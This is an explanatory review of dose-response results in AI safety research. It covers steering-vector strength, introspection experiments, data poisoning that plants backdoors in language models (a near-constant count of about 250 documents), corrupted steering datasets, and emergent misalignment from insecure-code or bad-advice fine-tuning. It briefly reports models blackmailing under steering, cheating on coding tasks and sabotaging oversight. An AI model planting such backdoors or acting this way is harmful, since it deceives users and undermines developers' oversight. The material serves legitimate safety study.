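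Yap argues that the direction of a push matters as well as its size, because the autonomy vector still worked at α = 3 and the deference vector did not. That comparison is weak because the deference vector is 2.7 times as long, so the same α gives a larger push. The tool-use vector is a better comparison. A tool-use push of 12.8 times the "RMS norm" of the residual stream left most tasks intact, while a deference push of only 10.2 times broke the model. RMS usually means the typical size of a single entry, and an activation with 2,048 entries is about 45 times as long as that. If Yap uses the term this way, the tool-use push would be roughly 28% of the activation's length.

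### Straight lines in fourteen models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) got much simpler curves in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They built a steering vector for each category of moral concern in a psychological theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). They tested 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Yu and colleagues measured how the model rated items on a moral questionnaire. They calculated each rating as the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them, without having it generate text. A model that gives 60% to a rating of 4 and 40% to a rating of 5 therefore scores 4.4. They expressed the dose as ρ, the length of the added steering vector divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer, and tested seven values: 0, ±0.05, ±0.10 and ±0.20.

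At each layer they fitted a straight line to the seven points. They kept the layers with a positive, statistically significant slope where the line explained at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.90), then chose the one with the steepest slope. At least one layer met these criteria for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral concern. Positive doses raised the matching score and negative doses lowered it.

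### Range, outcome and filter

Much of the disagreement comes from the range of doses tested. Yu and colleagues stopped at ρ = 0.20 to stay where the models still worked normally, so their experiment could not have found a decline at higher doses. Their lines also cover only a small part of the rating scale. The slope they report for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is 1.42, so the strongest push moved the score by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Almost any smooth curve, including the start of an inverted U, looks straight over such a short stretch.

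The shape of the curve also depends on the outcome measured. An average over five permitted ratings always lies between 1 and 5, even if the model would have written gibberish when answering freely. Bas and Novak's judge read whole answers and Yap counted completed tool calls, and both measures can collapse. Measures based on probabilities can also produce irregular curves. *Playing Devil's Advocate* compared the probabilities of two fixed answers, over a wider range relative to where its models broke down, and its full curves were not monotonic.

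The filter for a good fit can pass curves that clearly flatten. Take a hypothetical response of 0.46 at ρ = 0.05, 0.76 at 0.10 and 0.96 at 0.20, with the mirror image below zero. The last doubling of the dose adds only a quarter to the response, yet a straight line through the curve has an R² of 0.94 and passes. Only one layer has to pass, so a model with 32 layers has 32 chances. The 68 successes therefore show that nearly every model has a roughly linear response in at least one layer, but they don't show that steering is linear in general.

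Yu and colleagues checked 11 models for damage with 2,000 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU. Within ρ = ±0.20, no model lost more than 2.25 percentage points. At ±0.40 the worst loss was 5.2 points, though several models barely changed. Like the moral questionnaire, this test uses only the probabilities of a few permitted answers, so it could miss a loss of fluency. It could hardly detect any damage in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which scored 26.45% without steering, because guessing gets 25%. Both combinations that failed the linearity filter also came from this model.

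To test directly whether the moral curves turn down, someone would have to push the same vectors well past 0.20 and judge written answers.

### Why Gemma needed thousands and Qwen hundreds

*Playing Devil's Advocate* steered two models of similar size against sycophancy. The coefficients ran from 500 to 5,000 in either direction on Gemma 2 27B, and from 50 to 500 on Qwen 3 32B. All the vectors had length 1. The ranges differ tenfold because Qwen's activations are smaller at the layer where the vector is added. At a coefficient of 2,000, random vectors barely changed Gemma's sycophancy, but a random vector at that coefficient made Qwen produce repetitive non-answers.

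Dividing α by the typical length of the activations gives a fairer scale, ρ. To get that length, Yu and colleagues ran 10,000 web documents through each model and averaged the length of the last token's activation at every layer. They still used raw α to choose a layer, because activations tend to grow with depth, and that growth alone would make a late layer look more responsive per unit of ρ.

Normalising each push by the size of the activations does not make steering curves match across models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) did this for nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters and still found very different curves. The study followed up work by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which steering Claude towards desperation raised its rate of blackmail in a test from 22% to 72%.

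Jeong raised the dose from 0.005 to 0.05 and measured perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text low probability. In GPT-2, perplexity rose from 29.8 to 52.1, and the text stayed readable. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it rose from 28.7 to 1,253, and the text became incoherent. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 1B, it fell from 60.5 to 19.6 even though the text got worse, because the model was repeating the same few words and repetition is easy to predict.

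Jeong added the vector at every layer, so the pushes accumulate, and a model with more layers gets more of them. This helps explain why equal doses had such unequal effects. In a 24-layer model, pushes of 0.05 add up to 1.2 times the length of an activation if that length stays constant. Yu and colleagues pushed at only one layer, so their 0.20 could be a smaller total dose than Jeong's 0.05.

The other is how tightly a model's activations cluster. Jeong compared the activations for unrelated factual sentences and found an average cosine similarity of 0.988 in Gemma-3 and 0.686 in Llama-3.2. Two activations of length 1 are 0.15 apart if their cosine is 0.988 and 0.79 apart if it is 0.686. A push of 0.05 covers about a third of the distance between two typical texts in Gemma-3 but a sixteenth in Llama-3.2. The spread of the activations might be a better unit than their length. However, the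 Llama model's text broke down badly too, so clustering can't be the whole explanation.

Jeong's GPT-2 sweep also produced the sharpest step in any of these experiments. When Jeong steered an aggressive text towards calm, an independent classifier's probability of anger fell from 0.945 at a dose of 0.01 to 0.041 at 0.02. Jeong had the model always pick its most likely next token, so a small shift in probabilities can replace one word and change the text that follows. A sudden flip in the output therefore need not mean a sudden change inside the model, but Jeong also found the flip at the same dose when measuring the activations.

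### Random vectors as a yardstick

*Playing Devil's Advocate* tested steering vectors for three "critical" roles: Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge. Other researchers had built the vectors from a model playing those roles, without any data on sycophancy. The test questions came from a survey of philosophers' views. Each question stated the user's opinion and offered two answers. The score was the log-probability of the answer that agreed with the user minus that of the other answer, so a negative change in the score means less sycophancy.

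Ten random vectors of the same length served as the placebo control:

| | Gemma, coefficient 2,000 | Qwen, coefficient 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Average change with random vectors | −0.15 | −0.76 |
| Standard deviation among random vectors | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Distance of role vectors beyond the random average | 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations | 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations |

The Gemma result is fairly convincing. On Qwen, however, random vectors produced between a third and nearly half of the role vectors' effect, and some random vectors had much larger effects than others. A vector built specifically from sycophantic and honest answers was no easier to distinguish from random vectors on Qwen than the role vectors were. The paper warns that part of the effect on Qwen may be a general sensitivity to disturbance.

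Qwen's higher baseline could explain some of this. Without steering, it gave the sycophantic answer 84% of the time. Any disturbance that only made its choice between two answers more random would pull that rate towards 50%, and the drop could be mistaken for greater honesty. Gemma started at 59.7%, so the same randomness would lower its rate less.

The role vectors' effects were statistically significant on both models, but those tests compared steering with no steering. The paper did not test the role vectors against the random ones. Ten random vectors would support only a weak test, because a role vector no different from the random ones would still have one chance in eleven of producing the largest reduction. A test by rank alone needs at least 19 random vectors to reach the 5% level.

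### Prompts that move the wrong way

An average steering curve can rise even when steering lowers the score on many individual prompts. If steering raises the score by 3 on six prompts and lowers it by 1 on four others, the average still rises by 1.4.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often steering has the opposite of its intended effect. They steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-answer questions, each about a different behaviour, such as preferring small immediate rewards. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. The average effect was positive for all seven ways of writing the prompts used to build the vectors, but on about a third of the test questions, steering made the target answer less likely relative to the alternative. That share ranged from 3% for the most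 reliable behaviour to 50% for the least.

The usual summary of a sweep cannot show these reversals because it averages over questions. The standard score Braun describes takes the mean response across all questions at each of seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, then the slope of a line through those means. The one-third figure is also limited, because Braun and colleagues ran most of their tests at a coefficient of 1. Some prompts that move the wrong way at that coefficient might move the right way at a higher one, and only a separate curve for each prompt would show this.

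Braun and colleagues traced much of the difference between behaviours to the examples used to build each vector. A steering vector is the average difference in activations across pairs of answers. When the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions, the average represented most of them well, and steering was stronger and backfired less often. Steering also worked better where the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the vector.

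Differences that point in scattered directions partly cancel, so the average vector is shorter relative to the individual differences. A coefficient of 1 may therefore give a smaller push for the behaviours that are hard to steer. This could explain some of the gap in average effect, but it would not by itself explain why a prompt moves in the wrong direction.

Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) across their 50 behaviours between steering success and the size of the gap between positive and negative examples. This does not contradict the earlier finding, because they did not measure how consistently the individual differences pointed the same way.

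Answer labels explain part of the problem. Braun reports that a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues found many reversals on the same sets of questions and linked some of them to a preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". If a vector promotes "A" as well as the behaviour, it will increase the behaviour when "A" is the matching answer but may reduce it when "B" is. *Playing Devil's Advocate* guarded against this by showing every question with its answers in both orders, which was sensible because Gemma chose the first option 93% of the time.

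### Can a model tell that someone is steering it?

Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced a different use of steering that measures the model's own report of being steered. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenters add the vector for a known concept to the model's activations and ask whether it notices an injected thought. The model has to say yes and name the concept. They test 50 randomly chosen concepts at different layers.

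Claude Opus 4.1 did best at injection strengths of 2 and 4, with roughly equal results at each. The best layer for injection was about two thirds of the way through the model. With later injections, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injected thought, or reported one only after writing the word, when it could have inferred the injection from its own answer.

The best success rates were low. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar, Yang and colleagues, puts them at about 20% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, with almost no false alarms when nothing was injected. If each of the 50 concepts counts once, 20% is ten successes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. A sample that size would reveal only large differences between two injection strengths.

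Other researchers have since reproduced the detection result in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) did so in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering it only while it processed the first turn of the conversation. Signs of detection appeared in the middle layers and weakened in the final ones, so a success rate based on written answers may understate how often the model registers the injection. Macar and colleagues found that detection was strongest when the model was playing the assistant role it had learned in later training.

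Noticing an injection and naming the injected concept are separate responses, and the success criterion combines them. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models can detect an anomaly even when they cannot reliably identify the concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words. Training narrows the gap between detection and naming but does not close it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a model that Rivera and Africa fine-tuned for the task, which detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts it had not trained on, with no false alarms.

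*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but questions whether this amounts to introspection, since a model might just be reacting to an irregularity and reporting it. Trials with no injection cannot settle this, because they contain no irregularity. A stronger control disturbs the model in some other way. *Latent Introspection* describes a study that used matched changes to the input text as this control, and models that could detect injections did not reliably distinguish them from the text changes.

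## Is the dose of poisoned data a share or a number of documents?

An attacker who cannot change a model's activations may still be able to poison its training data, which means planting text in it to change how the trained model behaves. The dose can be measured as the number of poisoned documents or as their share of the dataset. For simple backdoors, the number predicts the result much better, but the share is the better measure for a model's general quality and for steering vectors built from corrupted examples.

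A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, so ordinary tests can miss it. An attacker could plant one during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, because developers take much of the training text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish.

Early studies of pretraining stated the dose as a percentage, which suits the question of how much of the web an attacker could control. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one common training dataset. Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and trained models of every size on the same amount of text. Every model was therefore trained on the same number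 of poisoned documents, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number.

The difference matters because developers usually train larger models on more text. If an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data, larger models are harder to poison. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of a model's 260 billion training tokens would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

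### One count, many percentages

To test this, Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained one set of models of each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they trained separate models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They used three random seeds for each number of poisoned documents, which made 72 models.

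The poisoned documents taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger, a backdoor that is easy to measure during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests could not be detected at that stage, because a model without safety training may answer them anyway. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity increased by more than 50 with the trigger.

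With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250 or 500, it succeeded at every model size, and by the end of training perplexity had risen by more than 200. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the size of each dataset turns the same few counts into very different shares:

| Model size | Training tokens | 100 documents (failed) | 250 documents (worked) | 500 documents (worked) |
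|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million, half data | 6 billion | 0.0028% | 0.0070% | 0.0140% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% | 0.0070% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00042% | 0.0011% | 0.0021% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.00030% | 0.00060% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00016% | 0.00032% |

In these results, the number of poisoned documents, unlike their share of the dataset, separates every attack that worked from all those that failed. A share of 0.0028% failed in the smallest dataset, while 0.00016%, about a seventeenth as much, worked in the largest.

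The choice of horizontal axis therefore decides whether the dose-response curves coincide. Suppose the half-maximal dose is 175 documents for every model. Plotted against the number of documents, the curves for the 600-million-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models coincide. Plotted against the share, the smaller model's half-maximal dose is about 0.0025% and the larger model's is 0.00011%, so the larger model looks 22 times as sensitive. If the effect depended on the share instead, the curves would coincide on the share axis, and the larger model would look 22 times as resistant on the count axis.

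The "near-constant" number of poisoned documents needed could still rise by up to two and a half times between the smallest dataset and the largest, because the three counts tested only place the minimum somewhere between 100 and 250. The curves recorded during training narrow this range somewhat. At any given fraction of training, models assigned the same number of poisoned documents had seen about the same number of them, and the backdoor took hold at similar points across sizes, most consistently with 500 documents.

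The main comparison also changes model size and the amount of clean text together. Larger models learn from fewer examples, but the extra clean text they train on might dilute the poison. A constant count could mean that neither factor matters much or that they cancel out. The models trained on half and double the usual data help separate the two, because they vary the clean text fourfold at a fixed size. At 600 million parameters, 100 poisoned documents failed with half the data. If only the share mattered, 400 should fail with double the data, but 250 were enough to poison the model. This check covers only the two smallest model sizes.

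### Fine-tuning and the order of the data

Fine-tuning allows a wider test because the experimenter can keep the same model and change only the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and used GPT-4o to judge whether the model complied. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined the attack's success rate.

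They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after the trigger. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

The amount of clean data did have a small effect. Souly and colleagues searched for a formula linking the success rate to the number of poisoned examples β and the dataset size n. For Llama they found

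success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. They warn that many other formulas would fit about as well. This one cannot give a success rate above 86%, although one of their Llama models, fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples, complied 96% of the time.

Clean text probably dilutes the poison so little because it never contains the trigger and so does not contradict the poisoned examples. The Llama experiment shows that unrelated clean data barely dilutes the poison, but it does not show what a large surplus of refusals would do. Only the harmless material grew, while the datasets always contained one refusal of an untriggered harmful question for every poisoned example, so poisoned examples made up half of all the harmful questions in every run.

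The number of poisoned examples needed can also change with the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. In one set of GPT-3.5 Turbo runs, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20 as the learning rate rose sixteenfold.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how they are grouped. Models train on batches of examples and update their parameters once per batch. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, but the model needed more of them when they were packed densely into fewer batches. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the model must make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Fifty poisoned examples produce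 only one update if they are all in the same batch, but fifty if each is in a different batch. If the hypothesis is right, the number of documents is the applied dose and the number of poisoned updates is closer to the delivered dose.

Clean data can also weaken a backdoor when it comes after the poisoned data. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 further clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. The number of poisoned examples is therefore a good measure of dose when they are mixed evenly through the data, but not when a long stretch of clean training follows them.

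### How far the result reaches

The backdoors in the pretraining experiments were simple and low-stakes, making the model produce gibberish or switch to German after a trigger. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as an AI agent taking malicious actions in particular circumstances, would need more poisoned data. The largest model they pretrained had 13 billion parameters, so their conclusion that poisoning gets easier as models grow is an extrapolation for larger models.

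They also did not show that a backdoor from pretraining would survive the training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. Their own small tests suggest that simple backdoors may not. As a stand-in for safety training, they took models with the German backdoor and fine-tuned them on German questions answered in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training cut it almost to zero in Pythia. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found that backdoors persisted better in larger models, but they did not plant theirs during pretraining.

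### When the share is the natural dose

A small amount of poison can install a backdoor and leave the rest of the model almost untouched. Poisoning changed one Pythia model's score by at most one percentage point on each of eight standard benchmarks. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied the loss of general quality instead, using much larger doses. Their poison was similar, a trigger followed by gibberish or by a switch into French, but they measured how well the model predicted clean text.

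They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters at several poison rates. The poison rate ε is the share of training tokens that come from poisoned text. For each poisoned model they trained a clean one with the same design and token budget. The response Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, so Δ = 0.05 means that the poisoned model's perplexity is 5% higher. The results approximately followed a power law:

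Δ ≈ C · ε^a

On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope a. Doubling the poison rate multiplies the damage by 2 if a = 1, by 2.8 if a = 1.5 and by 4 if a = 2.

The share is a natural dose here because training minimises (1 − ε) times the loss on clean text plus ε times the loss on poisoned text, where ε is the poisoned share. Doubling both kinds of text leaves these weights unchanged. The token budget is also fixed, so a higher poisoned share leaves less clean text to learn from.

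### Why a smooth model predicts a quadratic

Halder and colleagues found exponents that were not whole numbers, which is surprising because a simple example gives an exponent of 2. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and its loss is ½θ² on clean text and ½(θ − 1)² on poisoned text. Training on clean text alone gives θ = 0. If a share ε of the text is poisoned, training minimizes the mixed loss at θ = ε, where the clean loss is ½ε². A poison rate of 2% therefore raises the clean loss by 0.0002, and a rate of 4% raises it by 0.0008, four times as much.

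The same argument works with many parameters. A small amount of poison shifts the best parameters by a distance proportional to ε. Near its minimum, the clean loss rises as the square of the distance from that minimum, so the damage is proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that this is the general result whenever the losses are smooth enough (analytic) and the clean model sits at a proper minimum. A power law with an exponent such as 1.4 that holds all the way down to ε = 0 would mean that one of these conditions fails.

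They propose that the break comes from rare but informative examples. Suppose a learner limits the influence of extreme examples with a cutoff τ. A low cutoff discards useful information from rare clean examples, while a high one lets poisoned examples pull harder. If the first error shrinks as τ^(−β) and the second grows as ε·τ^γ, the best cutoff balances the two, and the damage follows a power law with exponent

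a = 2β/(β + γ)

If β = 2 and γ = 1, the two errors balance at τ = 10 when ε = 0.001, and each is 0.01. When ε = 0.008, they balance at τ = 5, and each is 0.04. Damage is proportional to the square of the error, so an 8-fold increase in poison raises the damage 16-fold, which corresponds to an exponent of 4/3.

According to Halder and colleagues, training time acts as the cutoff in a language model. Training quickly fits the directions in which the loss curves steeply but takes much longer to fit the nearly flat ones, where a little poison can move the parameters a long way. This would explain why the exponent drifts during training. Before a model reaches its minimum, the loss still has a slope, so a small shift in the parameters changes the loss in proportion to ε and the exponent starts near 1. In their theory, it then rises towards a value between 1 and 2 in larger models. In smaller models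 it falls instead, because the training and evaluation losses are lowest at slightly different parameters.

Both the exponent and C also increased with model size when each model had used its planned token budget. A larger C means more damage, but a larger exponent makes the damage shrink faster as the poison rate falls. For example, if a small model has C = 1 and an exponent of 1, and a large model has C = 4 and an exponent of 1.5, the small model is damaged more at a poison rate of 1% and the large one is damaged more at 10%. The largest model's listed budget of 39.9 billion tokens is about twice what the paper's formula gives, so longer training may account for some of the difference between it and the smaller models.

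The experiments are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism than the proof might suggest. Over a limited range, a smooth curve can look like a power law with a fractional exponent. If the damage were ε + 20ε², a straight line drawn on logarithmic axes from ε = 1% to 10% would have a slope of 1.4 and differ from the true curve by only 16% in the middle. Halder and colleagues consider such a linear term and argue that it cannot explain the exponents of their stronger models. But they acknowledge that low poison rates need further experiments and that their account of real models depends on unproven assumptions.

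Their solvable model also suggests that clean data should dilute the poison when every feature of the data appears in many clean examples, because these outweigh the poisoned ones. If a feature appears in only a few clean examples, a single poisoned example can dominate that feature. A backdoor trigger resembles an extreme case of this, since it appears in no clean examples.

### Corrupted examples in a steering vector

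Poison can also enter the much smaller datasets that researchers use to build steering vectors. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted up to 40% of the example pairs for six behaviours, including power-seeking and a preference for immediate rewards. They built each vector from 800 pairs using the difference of means and tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how far steering raised the score of the answer that matched the behaviour over that of its alternative. Steering mostly held up when 10% to 20% of the pairs were corrupted, but could deteriorate sharply beyond that.

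Much of this follows from the vector being an average. Swapping the positive and negative examples in a share p of the pairs turns the vector v into roughly (1 − 2p)v. The vector keeps its direction, but its length falls to 60% of the original when 20% of the pairs are swapped, and to 20% when 40% are swapped. Replacing examples with random sentences also shortened the vector without turning it much, and did less harm than swapping. Both kinds of corruption mainly reduce the delivered dose. Anderson and colleagues tuned α on the clean vector and then held it fixed. They point out that swapped labels would barely affect steering if the length were retuned. With 20% of the pairs swapped, multiplying α by 1.67 would restore the original push.

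Examples of a different behaviour do more damage because they change the vector's direction as well as shortening it. If w is the vector for the other behaviour, the result is (1 − p)v + pw. One tested pair of behaviours had a cosine similarity of −0.67. If their vectors were equally long, 30% corruption would halve the push towards the intended behaviour and cut the push away from the other one by three quarters. A user might notice the weaker steering but miss the side effect. The other behaviour became more likely in several tests, though not in some tests on the two larger models.

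A different averaging method, which gives less weight to examples far from the centre, removed much of the harm. It was less reliable when the two behaviours were similar, and in one such case it treated the genuine examples as the outliers.

Anderson and colleagues also repeated part of the study with 8,068 training pairs, and the effect of a given percentage of corrupted pairs barely changed. At 20%, the larger set had about 1,600 corrupted pairs instead of 160. If the damage depended on the number of corrupted pairs, ten times as many should have done far more.

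Even the share of wrong examples can be too narrow a measure, because correctly labelled data can also distort a vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compared a balanced dataset with one of equal size in which about 90% of the examples came from a single group of topics. On the unbalanced dataset, one standard method's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and its vector pointed largely along the topic direction. Removing that direction raised the score to 0.583, so the topic imbalance very probably caused the drop.

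### Finding the unit by experiment

The right unit of dose therefore has to be measured, and it can differ between two outcomes of the same poison. One way to find it is to vary the number of bad examples and the size of the dataset separately, and record how many bad examples it takes to reach a fixed response. If that number grows as n^k, where n is the dataset size, the count is the right unit when k = 0 and the share is the right unit when k = 1. The Llama formula gives a k of about 0.03, because 100 times as much data raised the requirement only from 30 bad examples to 34. For a steering vector, the averaging formula gives k = 1. k can also fall between 0 and 1, in which case the curves for different dataset sizes would not coincide when plotted against either the count or the share.

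An experiment with a single dataset size cannot measure k. If a researcher raises the share of bad examples in a set of 6,000 fine-tuning examples from 10% to 20%, the number of bad examples also doubles, from 600 to 1,200. The dose-response curve has the same shape whether it is plotted against the share or the number, and the percentage at which a model becomes misaligned may be different in a dataset of 60,000.

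## How much misaligned fine-tuning data does it take to misalign a model broadly?

In experiments that mix good and bad fine-tuning data, broad misalignment has appeared when bad data made up from about 3% to 75% of the mix. Much of this variation comes from differences in the good data and the test questions, so none of these figures can serve as a general safety limit.

### What a mixing experiment varies

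The usual design fixes the total number of fine-tuning examples and replaces some of the good ones with bad ones. With 6,000 examples, a mixing fraction of 25% means 1,500 bad examples and 4,500 good ones. This design has the advantage of giving every model the same amount of training. But each increase in the bad share also removes good examples, so either change could cause a rise in misalignment.

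As with backdoors, the right unit of dose could be the share of bad examples or their number. A second series of models, with the number of bad examples held constant, would separate the two:

| Series | Bad examples | Good examples | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total | 300 | 5,700 | 5% |
| Fixed total | 1,500 | 4,500 | 25% |
| Fixed total | 4,500 | 1,500 | 75% |
| Fixed number of bad examples | 1,500 | 28,500 | 5% |
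| Fixed number of bad examples | 1,500 | 4,500 | 25% |
| Fixed number of bad examples | 1,500 | 500 | 75% |

If the lower three models are equally misaligned, good data does not dilute the effect of the bad data. If their misalignment rises as it does in the upper three, the share of bad data is the right measure of dose. The second series has its own confound, because the amount of training varies from 2,000 to 30,000 examples.

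### 75% for code, 25% for health advice

Wang and colleagues used the fixed-total design to estimate how much of a dataset a developer would have to check. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, mixing secure with insecure code for one set of models and correct with subtly incorrect health advice for another. They found mild misalignment at 75% bad data for code and at 25% for health advice. They warn that 25% is not a lower bound, since poisoning researchers had already changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

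The gap between code and health advice may reflect a smaller maximum effect of insecure code rather than a greater tolerance for it. Even at 100%, insecure code produced less misalignment than bad advice did. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the tendency of models trained on code to answer unrelated questions with code, which their grader does not count as misaligned. A lower maximum effect raises the share of bad data at which misalignment becomes detectable, even when the half-maximal dose is the same. For example, suppose two Hill curves with n = 4 are both half-maximal at a bad share of 60%. A curve with a maximum effect of 60 percentage points passes 1% misaligned answers at a share of 22%, while one with a maximum of 10 points passes 1% only at 35%.

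### An internal feature that rises at 5%

Wang and colleagues found a much lower threshold in the same experiment when they examined the models' internal activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data, then steered GPT-4o along the 1,000 most promising.

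The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. In the mixing experiments, this feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the code or health data was bad, even though the same models scored 0% on the misalignment test.

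One intervention can have different apparent thresholds on two measures even if neither has a real threshold. Suppose a feature varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 1, and its average rises by 1 for every 25 percentage points of bad data. An answer comes out misaligned only when the feature exceeds 4. If the feature is normally distributed, the results look like this:

| Bad share | Average of the feature | Misaligned answers | Expected number in 1,000 answers |
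|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 | 0.003% | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.007% | 0.07 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 0.13% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.3% | 23 |
| 75% | 3.0 | 16% | 159 |

With 1,000 answers from each model, the feature's rise from 0 to 0.2 is about 4.5 standard errors, which is easily detectable, but those answers would almost certainly include no misaligned ones. An experimenter who measured the feature would therefore put the threshold at or below 5%, while one who counted misaligned answers would put it between 25% and 50%.

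Wang and colleagues have some evidence from a different experiment that the early rise makes a difference to behaviour. A model they trained to cheat on coding problems also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, and its toxic persona feature was more active. On other tests, training models to cheat in this way increased deception and sabotage of oversight. The mixing experiments in *Conditional misalignment* give a more direct reason to take the 5% figure seriously.

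### The same models under a coding prompt

*Conditional misalignment* diluted the insecure code with ordinary user requests answered by GPT-4.1, and found misaligned answers only when the test prompt mentioned coding. The test used eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, with 100 answers to each. In one condition, the prompt also told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The questions stayed the same and had nothing to do with code.

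| Test condition | Share of insecure code | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Every mix up to 90% | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| Coding prompt | 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Coding prompt | 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Each figure averages over the eight questions and at least three random seeds. *Conditional misalignment* reports that models trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers under the coding prompt. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature rise at the same percentage.

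Most of the response under the coding prompt comes at low doses. Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increases GPT-4o's response by only 2.7 percentage points. If the curves follow the Hill equation with n = 1 and start from zero, the share that produces half the maximum response is about 3% for GPT-4o and 11% for GPT-4.1. Two points are too few to test that formula, but they show that a sweep starting at 20% would miss most of the GPT-4o curve.

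The effect was not limited to the coding prompt. Putting the question inside a web application template also raised misalignment, as did providing a blank Python variable for the answer. A note that the user was a professional programmer had a more moderate effect. The pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from a different developer, with both insecure code and bad security advice. For the security advice, the trigger was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

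### Why one mix hides misalignment and another does not

*Conditional misalignment* found that GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned on ordinary questions when fine-tuned on data that was 90% insecure code, but Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment at 75%. Differences in grading can't easily explain this, because Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition of misalignment. However, they generated their own insecure code, which may explain part of the difference.

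The difference in the good data is a more likely explanation. Wang and colleagues diluted insecure code with secure code, so their fine-tuning data contained no answers to ordinary questions. *Conditional misalignment* used chat data, which did contain such answers. Every coding request in its data got insecure code and every other request got a good answer, so a model can fit the data by behaving badly only when it sees code. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code with each kind of good data would test this explanation.

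*Conditional misalignment* describes fine-tuning as causing both a general shift in behaviour and a shift tied to particular contexts. Diluting the data reduces the general shift but can leave much of the context-specific shift. Betley and colleagues had already seen both in models trained on insecure code alone, where the rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

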